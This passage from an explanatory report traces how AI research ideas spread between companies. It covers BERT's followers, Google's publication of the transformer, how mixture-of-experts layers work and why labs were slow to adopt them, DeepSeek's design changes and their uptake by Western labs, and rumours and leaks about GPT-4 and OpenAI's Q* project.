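| RoBERTa, ten times the text | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa, ten times the text and five times the steps | 90.2 |

Meta achieved two thirds of the gain before it added any text. But even in that first run, RoBERTa processed about three times as many text sequences as BERT had, and in the last run about sixteen times as many. The first run used 1,024 GPUs for about a day. So Meta overtook BERT largely by using more compute on Google's idea, which few university groups could have done.

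Liu and colleagues at Meta also cast doubt on a finding by Devlin and colleagues at Google that BERT got worse without next sentence prediction. They found that leaving it out did no harm and sometimes helped. They suspect that Google had removed the exercise for its comparison but kept feeding the model text in pairs of passages, a format designed for that exercise.

### The other followers

The remaining groups used even more of what Google had released. Zhang and colleagues, at Tsinghua and Huawei, started from Google's trained English weights because training from scratch would have cost too much. They added a component that supplies facts about people, places and works from Wikidata, a public database, and trained the combined model for one pass through Wikipedia. It beat BERT by 3.4 points on a test of identifying how two named things are related, and roughly matched it on GLUE.

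At the end of May 2019, Google updated BERT with English models trained using whole word masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together. In June, Cui and colleagues, at Harbin and the Chinese speech-technology company iFLYTEK, published a Chinese version. They ran Google's masking code unchanged, started from Google's Chinese weights and trained on chips in Google's cloud. Since written Chinese has no spaces between words, they used an existing program, LTP, to find where each word begins and ends.

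Huawei built NEZHA mostly from published parts. In *NEZHA*, Wei, Ren and colleagues (2019) combined BERT with whole word masking, a faster number format, and LAMB, a training algorithm that had cut BERT's training time from three days to 76 minutes. They added a different way of encoding the distance between two tokens, adapted from a formula in the transformer paper. In their tests, the smaller NEZHA model scored 79.3 on XNLI, two points more than BERT.

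Not everything that spread in this way was worth copying, and followers evidently copied some parts of BERT simply because BERT had them. Whole word masking gave Cui and colleagues modest gains, but it slightly lowered the XNLI score of Huawei's smaller model. For *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2022) later trained three Chinese models with different masking, which did about equally well on sentence-level tasks. NEZHA also kept next sentence prediction, although Meta had published evidence against it in July in the RoBERTa paper, which Wei and colleagues cite.

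### Why followers were so quick

Shared code saved followers from guessing at details that a paper leaves out. By October 2018 the transformer's design was common knowledge, so Devlin and colleagues did not describe it in full. They referred readers to the original paper, Google's code and an annotated online guide.

Training also took little compute by later standards. The smaller BERT took four days on 16 of Google's TPU chips, and the larger one took four days on 64. Fine-tuning BERT for a new task took at most an hour on one cloud TPU. GPT-4's training is estimated to have used nearly a million times as much compute as the larger translation transformer of 2017. Groups that could not afford even BERT's pretraining, such as the one at Tsinghua, could download the weights and avoid most of the cost.

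Shared benchmarks let everyone see quickly which ideas worked. GLUE scored entries against private answers, and the Chinese groups tested on overlapping sets of tasks, so a team could see from one table whether a rival's change was worth trying. Preprints, which researchers post online before journal or conference review, also let others read about new work without waiting for that review. Baidu released ERNIE's code even earlier, on 16 March 2019, a month before the paper.

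It is hard to tell how much each of these factors contributed, because they were all present at once. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, and Meta took 23 months to replicate the model. But GPT-3 was also far more expensive to train, so the withheld weights can't be the whole explanation. The table of uptake is also biased, since it includes only groups that succeeded and published.

### What Google gained and lost

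Google got useful research back from publishing. OpenAI's work with the transformer helped to shape BERT, which Google put into its search engine in 2019. Meta then showed, at its own expense, how to train BERT better. The transformer itself drew on other people's publications. Academic researchers had introduced attention for translation in 2014, and the shortcut connections between the transformer's layers came from Microsoft. These benefits only partly support the case for publishing, because a company that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers. It loses out only if others stop too, or if they improve its ideas less because they have not seen them.

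Publication also brought users to Google's products. Cui and colleagues thanked a Google programme that provided researchers with computing time. To test Baidu's model, ERNIE, they converted it to TensorFlow, Google's software for building neural networks. Baidu also had an interest in attracting users to its products, and had released ERNIE only for its own software, PaddlePaddle.

The benefits for reputation and hiring are harder to measure. Cottier and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft led all companies in AI publications and citations between 2010 and 2023. Many AI researchers come from universities, where careers depend on published work, so permission to publish probably helped Google recruit them. Publishing also made them easier for other employers to recruit. A footnote in the transformer paper lists what each of its eight authors contributed, and all eight later left Google,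 several to found AI companies.

Google patented the transformer, but the US patent office granted the patent only in October 2019, after every model in the table of uptake was already public. A patent can give its owner a claim to payment, but it cannot keep a method secret, because the owner has to publish the invention. The Apache licence also weakened the patent, because anyone who uses code under that licence gets free use of the patents the code depends on. The patent did not stop Google's competitors from building on the design.

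Publishing the transformer hurt Google mainly by strengthening a competitor. According to Márquez's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, OpenAI built ChatGPT on the transformer, and Google declared a "code red" and reorganised after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. By June 2023 OpenAI also had the largest known training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about three times the figure for Google's PaLM 2.

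It's less clear how much of this Google could have prevented by keeping the transformer to itself. Google had the idea and plenty of compute throughout the more than five years between the paper and ChatGPT. Other researchers were also looking for designs that ran well on parallel chips. Vaswani and colleagues discuss two such designs, ByteNet and ConvS2S, which replaced recurrence with convolutional layers. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right about how much compute the transformer saves at large scale, even a year or two of exclusive use could have been very valuable.

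Some of Google's staff now think the company would not publish the transformer paper today. Google DeepMind delays papers it considers strategic by six months, and Márquez recounts that one of its researchers told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...".

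## Published but slow to be adopted: mixture-of-experts

Google published the modern form of mixture-of-experts (MoE) in January 2017, five months before the transformer. By early 2022, researchers in Beijing and at Alibaba, Meta and Microsoft had built large MoE models. Yet until the French company Mistral released Mixtral in December 2023, most well-known language models with public designs remained dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole network. Almost all the largest open models now use MoE. Other labs had understood the idea for years, but making such models stable and cheap to run took much longer than copying BERT had.

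### How an MoE layer works

In each layer of a transformer, self-attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many, called experts, and adds a small router that picks a few experts for each token.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017), the output of the layer for a token x is:

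y = Σ G(x)ᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and G(x)ᵢ is the weight it gets. To find the weights, the router multiplies x by a table of learned numbers, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the k highest scores, turns them into weights with softmax, and sets all the other weights to zero. An expert with a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum, so the computer doesn't run it.

Suppose a layer has four experts, their scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1, and k is 2. Softmax turns the scores 2 and 1 into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The layer runs only the first two experts and adds 0.73 times the first output to 0.27 times the second. With a hundred more experts the model would be far larger, but each token would still pass through only two. The router and the experts are trained together, without anyone choosing what each expert specialises in.

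### Load balancing and communication

Without some correction, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts. An expert that gets more tokens early in training improves faster, so the router picks it even more often. When Shazeer and colleagues trained a model without any correction, its busiest expert had almost 18 times the average load, and the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 39.8. With a correction, the busiest expert had 1.14 times the average load and perplexity fell to 35.6.

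The usual correction is an extra penalty during training. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used this one:

penalty = αN Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert, and α is a small constant. With two experts and an even split, NΣfᵢPᵢ is 2 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 1. If the router sends every token to the same expert with certainty, the value is 2. Training therefore pushes the router towards an even split. But the penalty competes with the main goal of predicting text, so the model gets worse if α is too large.

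Communication is difficult because hundreds of experts don't fit on one chip, so developers spread them over many. At every MoE layer, each chip has to send its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts and then collect the results. Shazeer and colleagues pointed out that a cluster of GPUs can have thousands of times more computing power than bandwidth between the chips. GPUs are also inefficient with small batches, and MoE splits each batch among the experts. If 1,024 tokens each go to 2 of 256 experts, each expert gets only eight tokens on average.

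Google's researchers limited how many tokens each expert could accept. With 1,000 tokens, ten experts and a 25 per cent safety margin, the limit is 125. Any further token skips the expert and passes to the next layer unchanged. In the Switch Transformer experiments, this typically happened to less than 1 per cent of tokens.

### What DeepSeek-V3 saves

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), 58 of the model's 61 layers are MoE layers. Each has 256 routed experts, of which a token uses eight, and one shared expert, which every token uses. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 × 2,048 numbers, or 44 million parameters. All the experts together therefore hold about 656 billion parameters, but the nine that a token uses in each MoE layer add up to only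 23 billion. Every token also uses about 14 billion other parameters, most of them for attention.

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule, applied to only the active parameters, puts pretraining compute at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would have needed 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 18 times as much, to train on the same text.

A dense model of that size would also have been better, so the factor of 18 overstates the saving. A fairer comparison is with a dense model of equal quality. *DeepSpeed-MoE* (Rajbhandari, Li and colleagues at Microsoft, 2022) found that an MoE model with 52 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active, was about as good as a dense model with 6.7 billion and took a fifth of the training compute. Those models were much smaller and had an older design, so the figure for DeepSeek-V3 could be quite different.

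DeepSeek also improved how it handled balancing and communication. It gave each expert a bias, which the router added to the expert's score when choosing experts but ignored when weighting their outputs. After every training step, DeepSeek lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount. This let it keep the balancing penalty extremely small, and it never had to drop a token.

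Communication would have taken about as long as the calculations. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that does both at once and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each GPU to handle communication. They also sent each token to at most four of the eight machines that held a layer's experts.

### Google's models and the first copies

Researchers had proposed mixtures of experts by 1991. Shazeer and colleagues made the idea work in a large language model by placing one mixture-of-experts layer, with up to 137 billion parameters, between two LSTM layers. On a standard test of news text, their least compute-intensive model beat the best published result for the same number of passes through the data, using 6 per cent as much computation.

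*GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, June 2020) added mixture-of-experts layers to a transformer that translated 100 languages into English. The model had 600 billion parameters and took four days to train on 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips. Google's best dense model for the task had 2.3 billion parameters, translated less well and took more than ten times as much computing time to train.

The Switch Transformer followed in January 2021, with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to a single expert, although Shazeer and colleagues had conjectured that the router could not learn without comparing at least two. With the same computing budget, the largest Switch Transformer reached a given quality four times faster than Google's biggest dense T5 model.

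*GLaM* (Du, Huang and colleagues, December 2021) presented a general language model with 1.2 trillion parameters that beat GPT-3 overall on 29 tasks. Training it used a third of the energy that training GPT-3 did. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) gives at most 95 billion active parameters for GLaM, against 175 billion for GPT-3. Newer chips explain some of the energy saving, but not the halving of active parameters.

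Chinese groups were quick to start copying the method. In March 2021, two months after the Switch Transformer, *FastMoE* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) introduced free software for training MoE models on ordinary GPUs. Its developers worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a start-up called Recurrent AI. The Beijing academy used FastMoE for Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that it announced in June 2021. The same year, Alibaba trained versions of its M6 model with one trillion and then ten trillion parameters. Zhilin Yang, who later co-founded Moonshot, and Jie Tang, a co-founder of Zhipu, both worked on FastMoE, and their companies now build very large MoE models.

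In 2021, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues at Meta trained a model with 1.1 trillion parameters and released it with the code (*Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*). Microsoft's DeepSpeed-MoE followed in January 2022.

Chinese labs matched Google's parameter counts within about five months of the Switch Transformer, but a trillion parameters meant much less in an MoE model than in a dense one. Meta estimated that training its 1.1-trillion-parameter MoE model took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-3 needed. The early trillion-parameter models are evidence that followers had learned the method, but not that they could build a model as useful as the best dense ones.

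### Why wide use took so long

Fedus and colleagues asked in their paper why sparse models, which use only part of the network for each token, were not already common. Their first answer was the success of dense models. Dense models had improved each time developers made them bigger, and chips and software had developed to suit dense calculations. They also listed complexity, training difficulties and communication overhead.

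Training was unstable even at Google. When Fedus and colleagues trained a small Switch model entirely in bfloat16, a compact number format that speeds up training, it failed to learn. They fixed this by using more precise numbers only inside the router. But Switch-XXL, one of their two largest models, was still sometimes unstable, and they didn't train it for as long as T5. The other, with 1.6 trillion parameters, was stable but did far less calculation per token. A lab about to use months of computing time on one model had good reason to stay with a dense design when even the inventors couldn't explain the occasional failures.

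Meta's choices suggest that this worry lasted. Meta had trained a trillion-parameter MoE model in 2021, but it still chose a dense design for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, its largest Llama model when it was released in July 2024. Meta gave training stability as the reason.

Software was another obstacle. GShard depended on an extension to Google's compiler, and Fedus and colleagues designed the Switch Transformer for TPUs, which most outside labs didn't use. Jiaao He and colleagues complained that the only system able to train MoE models at scale was tied to Google's hardware and not public. A simple version in PyTorch, the software most researchers used, reached less than 5 per cent of a GPU's top speed.

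FastMoE let a developer turn a dense model into an MoE model with two lines of code, but communication between GPUs could still slow the model down. In a test with one GPU per machine, two GPUs together ran at half the speed of one, and eight were only about 25% faster than one. Knowing the formula for an MoE layer was of limited use to a lab without fast chip-to-chip connections and engineers who could exploit them.

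The benefit was also uncertain, because it depended on how much text a lab trained on. Shazeer and colleagues gained little from expanding the MoE layer beyond a billion parameters when they trained on a billion words, but with 100 billion words the model kept improving up to 68 billion parameters. Few groups outside the big companies trained on that much text in 2017.

Small models did gain from MoE. Fedus and colleagues saw an improvement with as few as two experts, and Artetxe and colleagues found that at modest compute budgets, MoE models matched dense models that used about four times as much compute. But this advantage shrank as the models grew, so a lab planning a very large training run could reasonably wonder how much would remain.

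MoE models were also disappointing when fine-tuned, which was how most people used language models in the years after BERT. After fine-tuning, Switch-XXL scored 87.5 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, while the dense T5 scored 89.3. Switch-XXL was trained on only about half as much text, but Artetxe and colleagues also found that MoE models had an advantage over dense ones except when fine-tuned. This mattered less once chatbots became popular, because their users type instructions instead of retraining the model.

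Running the finished models was expensive too. A computer must keep all the experts in memory, including those a given token doesn't use. Rajbhandari and colleagues gave the example of a Switch model with 7.4 billion parameters, which needed at least eight GPUs for training. A dense model with a tenth of the parameters fitted on one GPU and performed better. They described fast MoE inference as "challenging and unsolved". Their system made it up to 7.3 times faster and cheaper than existing MoE software.

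Serving an MoE model efficiently takes many chips and many users. DeepSeek generates DeepSeek-V3's answers on units of at least 320 GPUs, with one expert per GPU in each layer. With only a few users, most of those GPUs would sit largely unused. The boom in chatbots after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 probably made MoE more attractive, because a popular service has enough users to keep all the experts in use.

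### From Mixtral to trillion-parameter models

Mixtral was small enough to avoid much of the serving problem. It had 47 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, so it could run on two large GPUs. It matched or beat Meta's dense 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on most tests. Mistral released the weights under a free licence and contributed code to vLLM, a popular free program for running language models, so developers could use an MoE model without knowing how to train one. By then, a leak had also described GPT-4 as an MoE model.

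The table lists some of the main open MoE models since then.

| Released | Model | Developer | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Experts per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral | 47 | 13 | 2 of 8 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 671 | 37 | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 400 | 17 | 1 of 128, plus 1 shared |
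| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 1,000 | 32 | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 117 | 5 | 4 of 128 |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 675 | 41 | 4 of 128, plus 1 shared |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 1,600 | 49 | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2,800 | 104 | 16 of 896, plus 2 shared |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 Open | Meta | 816 | 42 | 8 of 256 |

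DeepSeek-V3 did a lot to settle the argument over whether MoE worked at large scale. Its pretraining had no unrecoverable loss spikes (sudden jumps in error). In DeepSeek's tests, the base model outperformed the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta had trained with more than ten times as much compute. This advantage can't all be attributed to MoE, because the two models also differed in their training data and number formats. Meta switched to MoE with Llama 4 just over three months after DeepSeek-V3 came out. It had probably made the decision before that release, since three months is a short time to redesign and train such a model.

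In Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open models' designs, every 2026 model with more than 33 billion parameters uses MoE. Besides DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese companies Ant Group, Xiaomi and Meituan have all released MoE models with a trillion parameters or more. Outside China, Mistral released a trillion-parameter model in October 2026, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released one with 975 billion parameters in July.

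### DeepSeek's changes and their spread to the West

In January 2024, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMoE, a design that made two changes to the MoE layer. The first was to divide the experts into smaller ones and use more of them for each token. If a layer has 16 experts and each token uses 2, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four and using 8 of the resulting 64 takes the same amount of computation but allows about 4.4 billion combinations. This lets the model match experts to each token much more precisely. The second change was to add shared experts to hold knowledge needed for every token, so the other experts don't each have to learn it.

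In May 2024 DeepSeek-V2 introduced a third change, multi-head latent attention. When a model writes an answer, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer (128 keys and 128 values of 128 numbers each). Latent attention compresses these into a vector of 512 numbers, plus 64 that record the token's position. This cuts storage by a factor of 57, which frees memory for more users or longer texts.

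The clearest case of a Western lab adopting all three changes is Mistral Large 3, released a year after DeepSeek-V3. ApX, a website that lists model specifications, gives these settings for it:

| Setting | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Length of each token's vector | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 128 |
| Compressed keys and values | 512 | 512 |
| Routed experts per layer | 256 | 128 |
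| Width of each expert | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Routed experts per token | 8 | 4 |
| Shared experts | 1 | 1 |

Mistral's experts are half as many and twice as wide, so their total size is the same. Mistral is very unlikely to have arrived at these numbers independently. ApX is a secondary source and gets the name of the attention method wrong, but the total size it gives matches the model card, Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. According to the card, Mistral trained the model from scratch on 3,000 Nvidia H200 GPUs, so it seems to have copied the design but trained its own weights.

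The year's delay included the time other labs took to notice DeepSeek-V3. In a separate article, Raschka writes that the model gained widespread attention and adoption only after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on it.

Small experts and shared experts have spread widely. According to Raschka's gallery, Google's Gemma 4 uses 8 of 128 experts plus a shared one, and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 uses 22 of 512 plus a shared one. The American coding company Poolside uses 8 of 256 plus a shared one. It is unclear how many of these labs got the shared expert from DeepSeek, because Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft had already combined a fixed network with chosen experts in 2022.

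The shared expert may not matter much either. OpenAI left it out of gpt-oss. Meta used one in Llama 4 but not in its 816-billion-parameter model, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists as Muse Spark 1.3 Open.

DeepSeek's balancing method has reached smaller American companies. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), from the start-up Arcee and two partners, describes a 400-billion-parameter model that uses the same type of router as DeepSeek-V3 and a modified rule for adjusting the experts' biases. Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens without any loss spikes. Five years earlier, Google had struggled to keep a model of that size stable.

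Latent attention has spread more slowly in the West. Mistral used it again in its small model of March 2026, and the chip maker AMD used a version in Instella-MoE in July. But the big open models from Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI use grouped-query attention, an older Google method in which several heads share the same keys and values. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* describes latent attention as more memory-efficient but more complex to engineer. The memory saving over grouped-query attention is also much smaller than 57-fold. A grouped-query model with eight sets of keys and values of the usual size stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer, about three and a half times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

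DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a later method in which the model attends to only the most relevant earlier tokens, took about a year to reach Mistral. It first appeared in an experimental version of DeepSeek-V3.2 in September 2025. Zhipu used it in GLM-5 in February 2026, and Mistral used a modified version in its trillion-parameter model in October 2026.

Chinese labs have also continued to adopt American changes to MoE. In March 2026 Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super with LatentMoE, which reduces traffic between chips by compressing each token's vector before sending it to the experts. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released four months later, uses a version of the technique called Stable LatentMoE.

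## Rumours, leaks and gossip

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published the model's test scores but not its size or design. Within four months, a detailed but unofficial description of both was online. Rumours like this can reach competitors long before a paper does, and sometimes no paper follows. They rarely contain a usable method. More often, a rival learns only that a research direction works, but that can be enough to change where it puts its researchers and compute.

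### What a competitor learns from a rumour

A lab that heard in 2023 that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, and believed it, would still have needed experiments to choose the number of experts, their size, how the router should pick them and whether to add a shared one. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) tested all of these choices before training a small open MoE model. They settled on 64 small experts per layer, with eight used for each token, and found that a shared expert did not help.

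A rumour can, however, change how likely a lab thinks an idea is to work. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A lab gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of paying off. A proper test would cost $20 million, and success would be worth $100 million. The expected return is $10 million, so the lab doesn't run the test. Then its managers hear that a rival has made the idea work. Suppose they would be five times as likely to hear this if the idea does work as if it doesn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by five:

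odds before = 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9

odds after = 5 × 1/9 = 5/9

probability after = 5 / (5 + 9) ≈ 36 per cent

The expected return is now about $36 million, so the test is worth running, even though nobody at the lab has learned anything about how the idea works.

The result depends heavily on the factor of five. If people in the industry would repeat the story almost as readily when it was false, the factor might be only 1.25, and the probability would rise only to 12 per cent, well short of the 20 per cent at which the test breaks even. A second report with the same factor of five would raise the probability from 36 to 74 per cent if it came from an independent source, but it would add nothing if both people were repeating what the same friend told them.

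Labs do reason roughly like this about the designs that rivals publish. Davis Blalock (2024), who worked on the MoE model DBRX at the software company Databricks, writes that developers assume a rival has tested its design choices, so they treat each lab that makes a given choice as evidence for it. One example was parallel attention, which runs a layer's attention and feed-forward steps at the same time instead of one after the other. When Blalock's team read that ByteDance had used it in MegaScale, a training system, they thought it more likely that they could use it too, but in their own tests it always reduced quality too much.

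### The GPT-4 leak

The first hints about GPT-4 came before its release. In January 2023, *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) argued that dense models were approaching a limit on cost. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, promised to describe to paying subscribers the techniques that would get past this limit, including some that OpenAI would use in GPT-4.

The design became a public topic in June. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on AI for Bing, hinted at it on 19 June, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. The next day George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said that GPT-4 combined eight models of 220 billion parameters each. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the PyTorch software who worked at Meta, replied on Twitter, "i might have heard the same". The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes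 him as adding that such information was "passed around but no one wants to say it out loud". So at least one person at a competitor had apparently heard about the design before the public did.

On 10 July, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023) gave a much fuller account, which it attributed to "many sources". Only subscribers could read it, but the details were soon on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin.

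| | Hotz, June 2023 | SemiAnalysis, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 × 220 billion = 1.76 trillion | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 8 | 16, of about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used at a time | Not stated | 2 |
| Meaning of "16" | Rounds of work on each answer | Number of experts |
| Training text | Not stated | About 13 trillion tokens |
| Training cost | Not stated | About $63 million |

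The two accounts nearly agree on the total but differ on how it is divided. The number 16 appears in both with different meanings, perhaps because somebody misheard or misremembered a detail. It is also unclear whether Hotz and SemiAnalysis had separate sources, so their agreement on the total may be weaker evidence than it seems.

Later evidence supports the broad claim. At an event in March 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave GPT-4's size as about 1.8 trillion parameters (AIwire, 2024). Nvidia's presentation there mentioned a "GPT-MoE" of that size, which many people took to be GPT-4, according to Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024). Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips it used, so Huang could well have known the real figure, but he may also have repeated a number that was already widely known in the industry.

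OpenAI did not confirm it. In September 2024, Muennighoff and colleagues still wrote that GPT-4 "reportedly" used MoE, but they stated as fact that Google's Gemini 1.5 did. The finer details are more doubtful. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, so the $63 million figure is either wrong or covers only part of the work.

### Did any lab act on the leak?

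Patel and Wong called GPT-4's design replicable and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic, Tencent, Baidu and others to match the model soon. No lab is publicly known to have changed its plans because of what Patel, Wong or Hotz disclosed.

Mistral is the obvious candidate for a lab that used the rumours about GPT-4, though it hardly needed them. It released Mixtral less than six months after Hotz's claim, and The Decoder's *Mixtral* called the model essentially a small GPT-4. Mixtral has eight experts, the number Hotz gave for GPT-4, and uses two at a time, as SemiAnalysis said GPT-4 did. But Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had worked on sparse mixture-of-experts models at DeepMind, according to Ben's Bites' *How Mistral AI, an OpenAI competitor, rocketed to $2Bn in <12 months*. Google had also published a design with two experts per token in 2020.

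Databricks was working on MoE too. Blalock recalls that the DBRX team had already spent months using and extending MegaBlocks, a free library for training MoE models, when Mixtral came out "and got all the brand recognition from it". Mistral is thought to have used the same library, and Interconnects' *DBRX* mentions that Databricks engineers had been supporting Mistral's version. Both companies could therefore learn far more from shared code than from anything in the leak. The dates are consistent with the leak having encouraged Databricks, but equally consistent with it having made no difference.

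Two other cases suggest that the leak had little effect, at least at first. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu, most Chinese developers still believed in dense models in the second half of 2023, and MiniMax was unusual in studying MoE, which it did to save compute. At Meta, Chintala had heard the claim by June 2023, but the company still chose a dense design for Llama 3.1, which it released thirteen months later. Meta was concerned about unstable training, and it could not learn how to avoid this from a rumour that OpenAI had succeeded.

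The clearest sign that anyone built on the rumour is a small open-source project. In *airoboros LMoE*, Willison (2023) described new software that August as the first open implementation of GPT-4's rumoured pattern, which Willison understood as several models "each with a different specialty working together". Chintala's message had given the same impression by mentioning experts trained on different data and tasks. But nobody assigns specialities to the experts in an ordinary MoE model, so if the rumour did inspire the project, the developers copied a misunderstanding of the design.

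It would be hard to prove that the leak influenced a large lab, even if it did. Google's papers on MoE had been public for years, so a lab that adopted the method in late 2023 could have got the idea from them. To tell which source mattered, a historian would need internal records of why managers approved the project, and companies have no reason to publish those.

### Q* and Strawberry

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to his return four days later. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (Reuters, 2023) then reported, citing two unnamed people, that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough* (Hetzner, 2023) attributed the discovery to a secret project called Q\* (pronounced "Q star"). An internal memo acknowledged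 that the project existed, according to the news site ForkLog. The letter is less certain, because a source told The Verge that the board had never received one.

The reports contained little that an engineer could use. Q* could apparently solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild, and some of OpenAI's staff thought this was a big step. Outsiders tried to work out from the name how it worked. A popular guess was that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how valuable each possible action is, with A*, an old algorithm for finding the shortest route between two points.

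In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project now had the code name Strawberry. This time the journalists had seen an internal document, and their description was much better. OpenAI wanted to improve its models' reasoning through a special kind of post-training. One source compared the work to STaR, a method that Stanford researchers and others published in 2022. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning for many problems, and the developers then train it on the attempts that reached the right answer. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview and said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason before answering. A competitor who took the July report seriously would have known the general direction two months before the release.

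It is not known whether rivals took that direction because of the reports. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, says he has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about applying reinforcement learning to a model's written reasoning. If this is accurate, competitors had learned less from months of rumours than OpenAI thought. But the claim is hearsay, and he gives no dates.

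Other leading labs released their reasoning models only after o1, when they could also study the product. Rumours could still have influenced them earlier. A lab that moved a few researchers to the problem in December 2023 would have had a head start when o1 appeared, and outsiders would not have seen the move.

### False rumours and wrong guesses

In 2021 Andrew Feldman, head of the chip company Cerebras, told Wired that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters, citing conversations with OpenAI. By early 2023 people on social media were sharing a picture that showed GPT-3 as a small dot and GPT-4 as an enormous circle. Altman dismissed the 100 trillion figure in January 2023. If the later leak of 1.8 trillion is right, the rumoured figure was more than 50 times too high.

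A competent lab could have rejected the rumour with simple arithmetic. By Patel's estimate, training a dense model with one trillion parameters would have cost about $300 million, and one with ten trillion about $30 billion. The cost rises a hundredfold because the larger model also needs ten times as much text. At that rate, a model with 100 trillion parameters would have cost about $3 trillion. A sparse model would have been cheaper, but hardly by enough to make the rumour plausible. The rumour probably disappointed the public more than it misled OpenAI's competitors.

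A wrong guess is more likely to mislead a lab that is trying to catch up if it is plausible, as the guesses about o1 were. Many researchers thought that o1 used tree search when it answered a question. Tree search explores several possible next steps, scores the partial solutions and continues with the promising ones, much as DeepMind's AlphaGo did with moves in Go. The guess also fitted earlier speculation that the name Q* alluded to the A* search algorithm. An OpenAI researcher later described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

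By then others had put work into the idea. In November 2024 researchers at Alibaba released Marco-o1, a model inspired by o1 that used tree search. DeepSeek also tried tree search, but reported in January 2025 that it had failed to make it work at scale. Rumour was not the only reason for these attempts, since DeepSeek cited AlphaGo as its inspiration and tree search was a reasonable thing to try anyway. But a lab with less compute can run fewer such experiments, so a wrong guess about the leader's method wastes a larger share of its compute.

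### Conversation as a route of leakage

For their study of how to protect insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists in AI research, safety, and hardware and software security, mainly through a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. The participants consistently named human intelligence, which targets people instead of computers, as the most serious threat. They were especially concerned about employees accidentally giving away sensitive information in casual conversation, at conferences or on social occasions.

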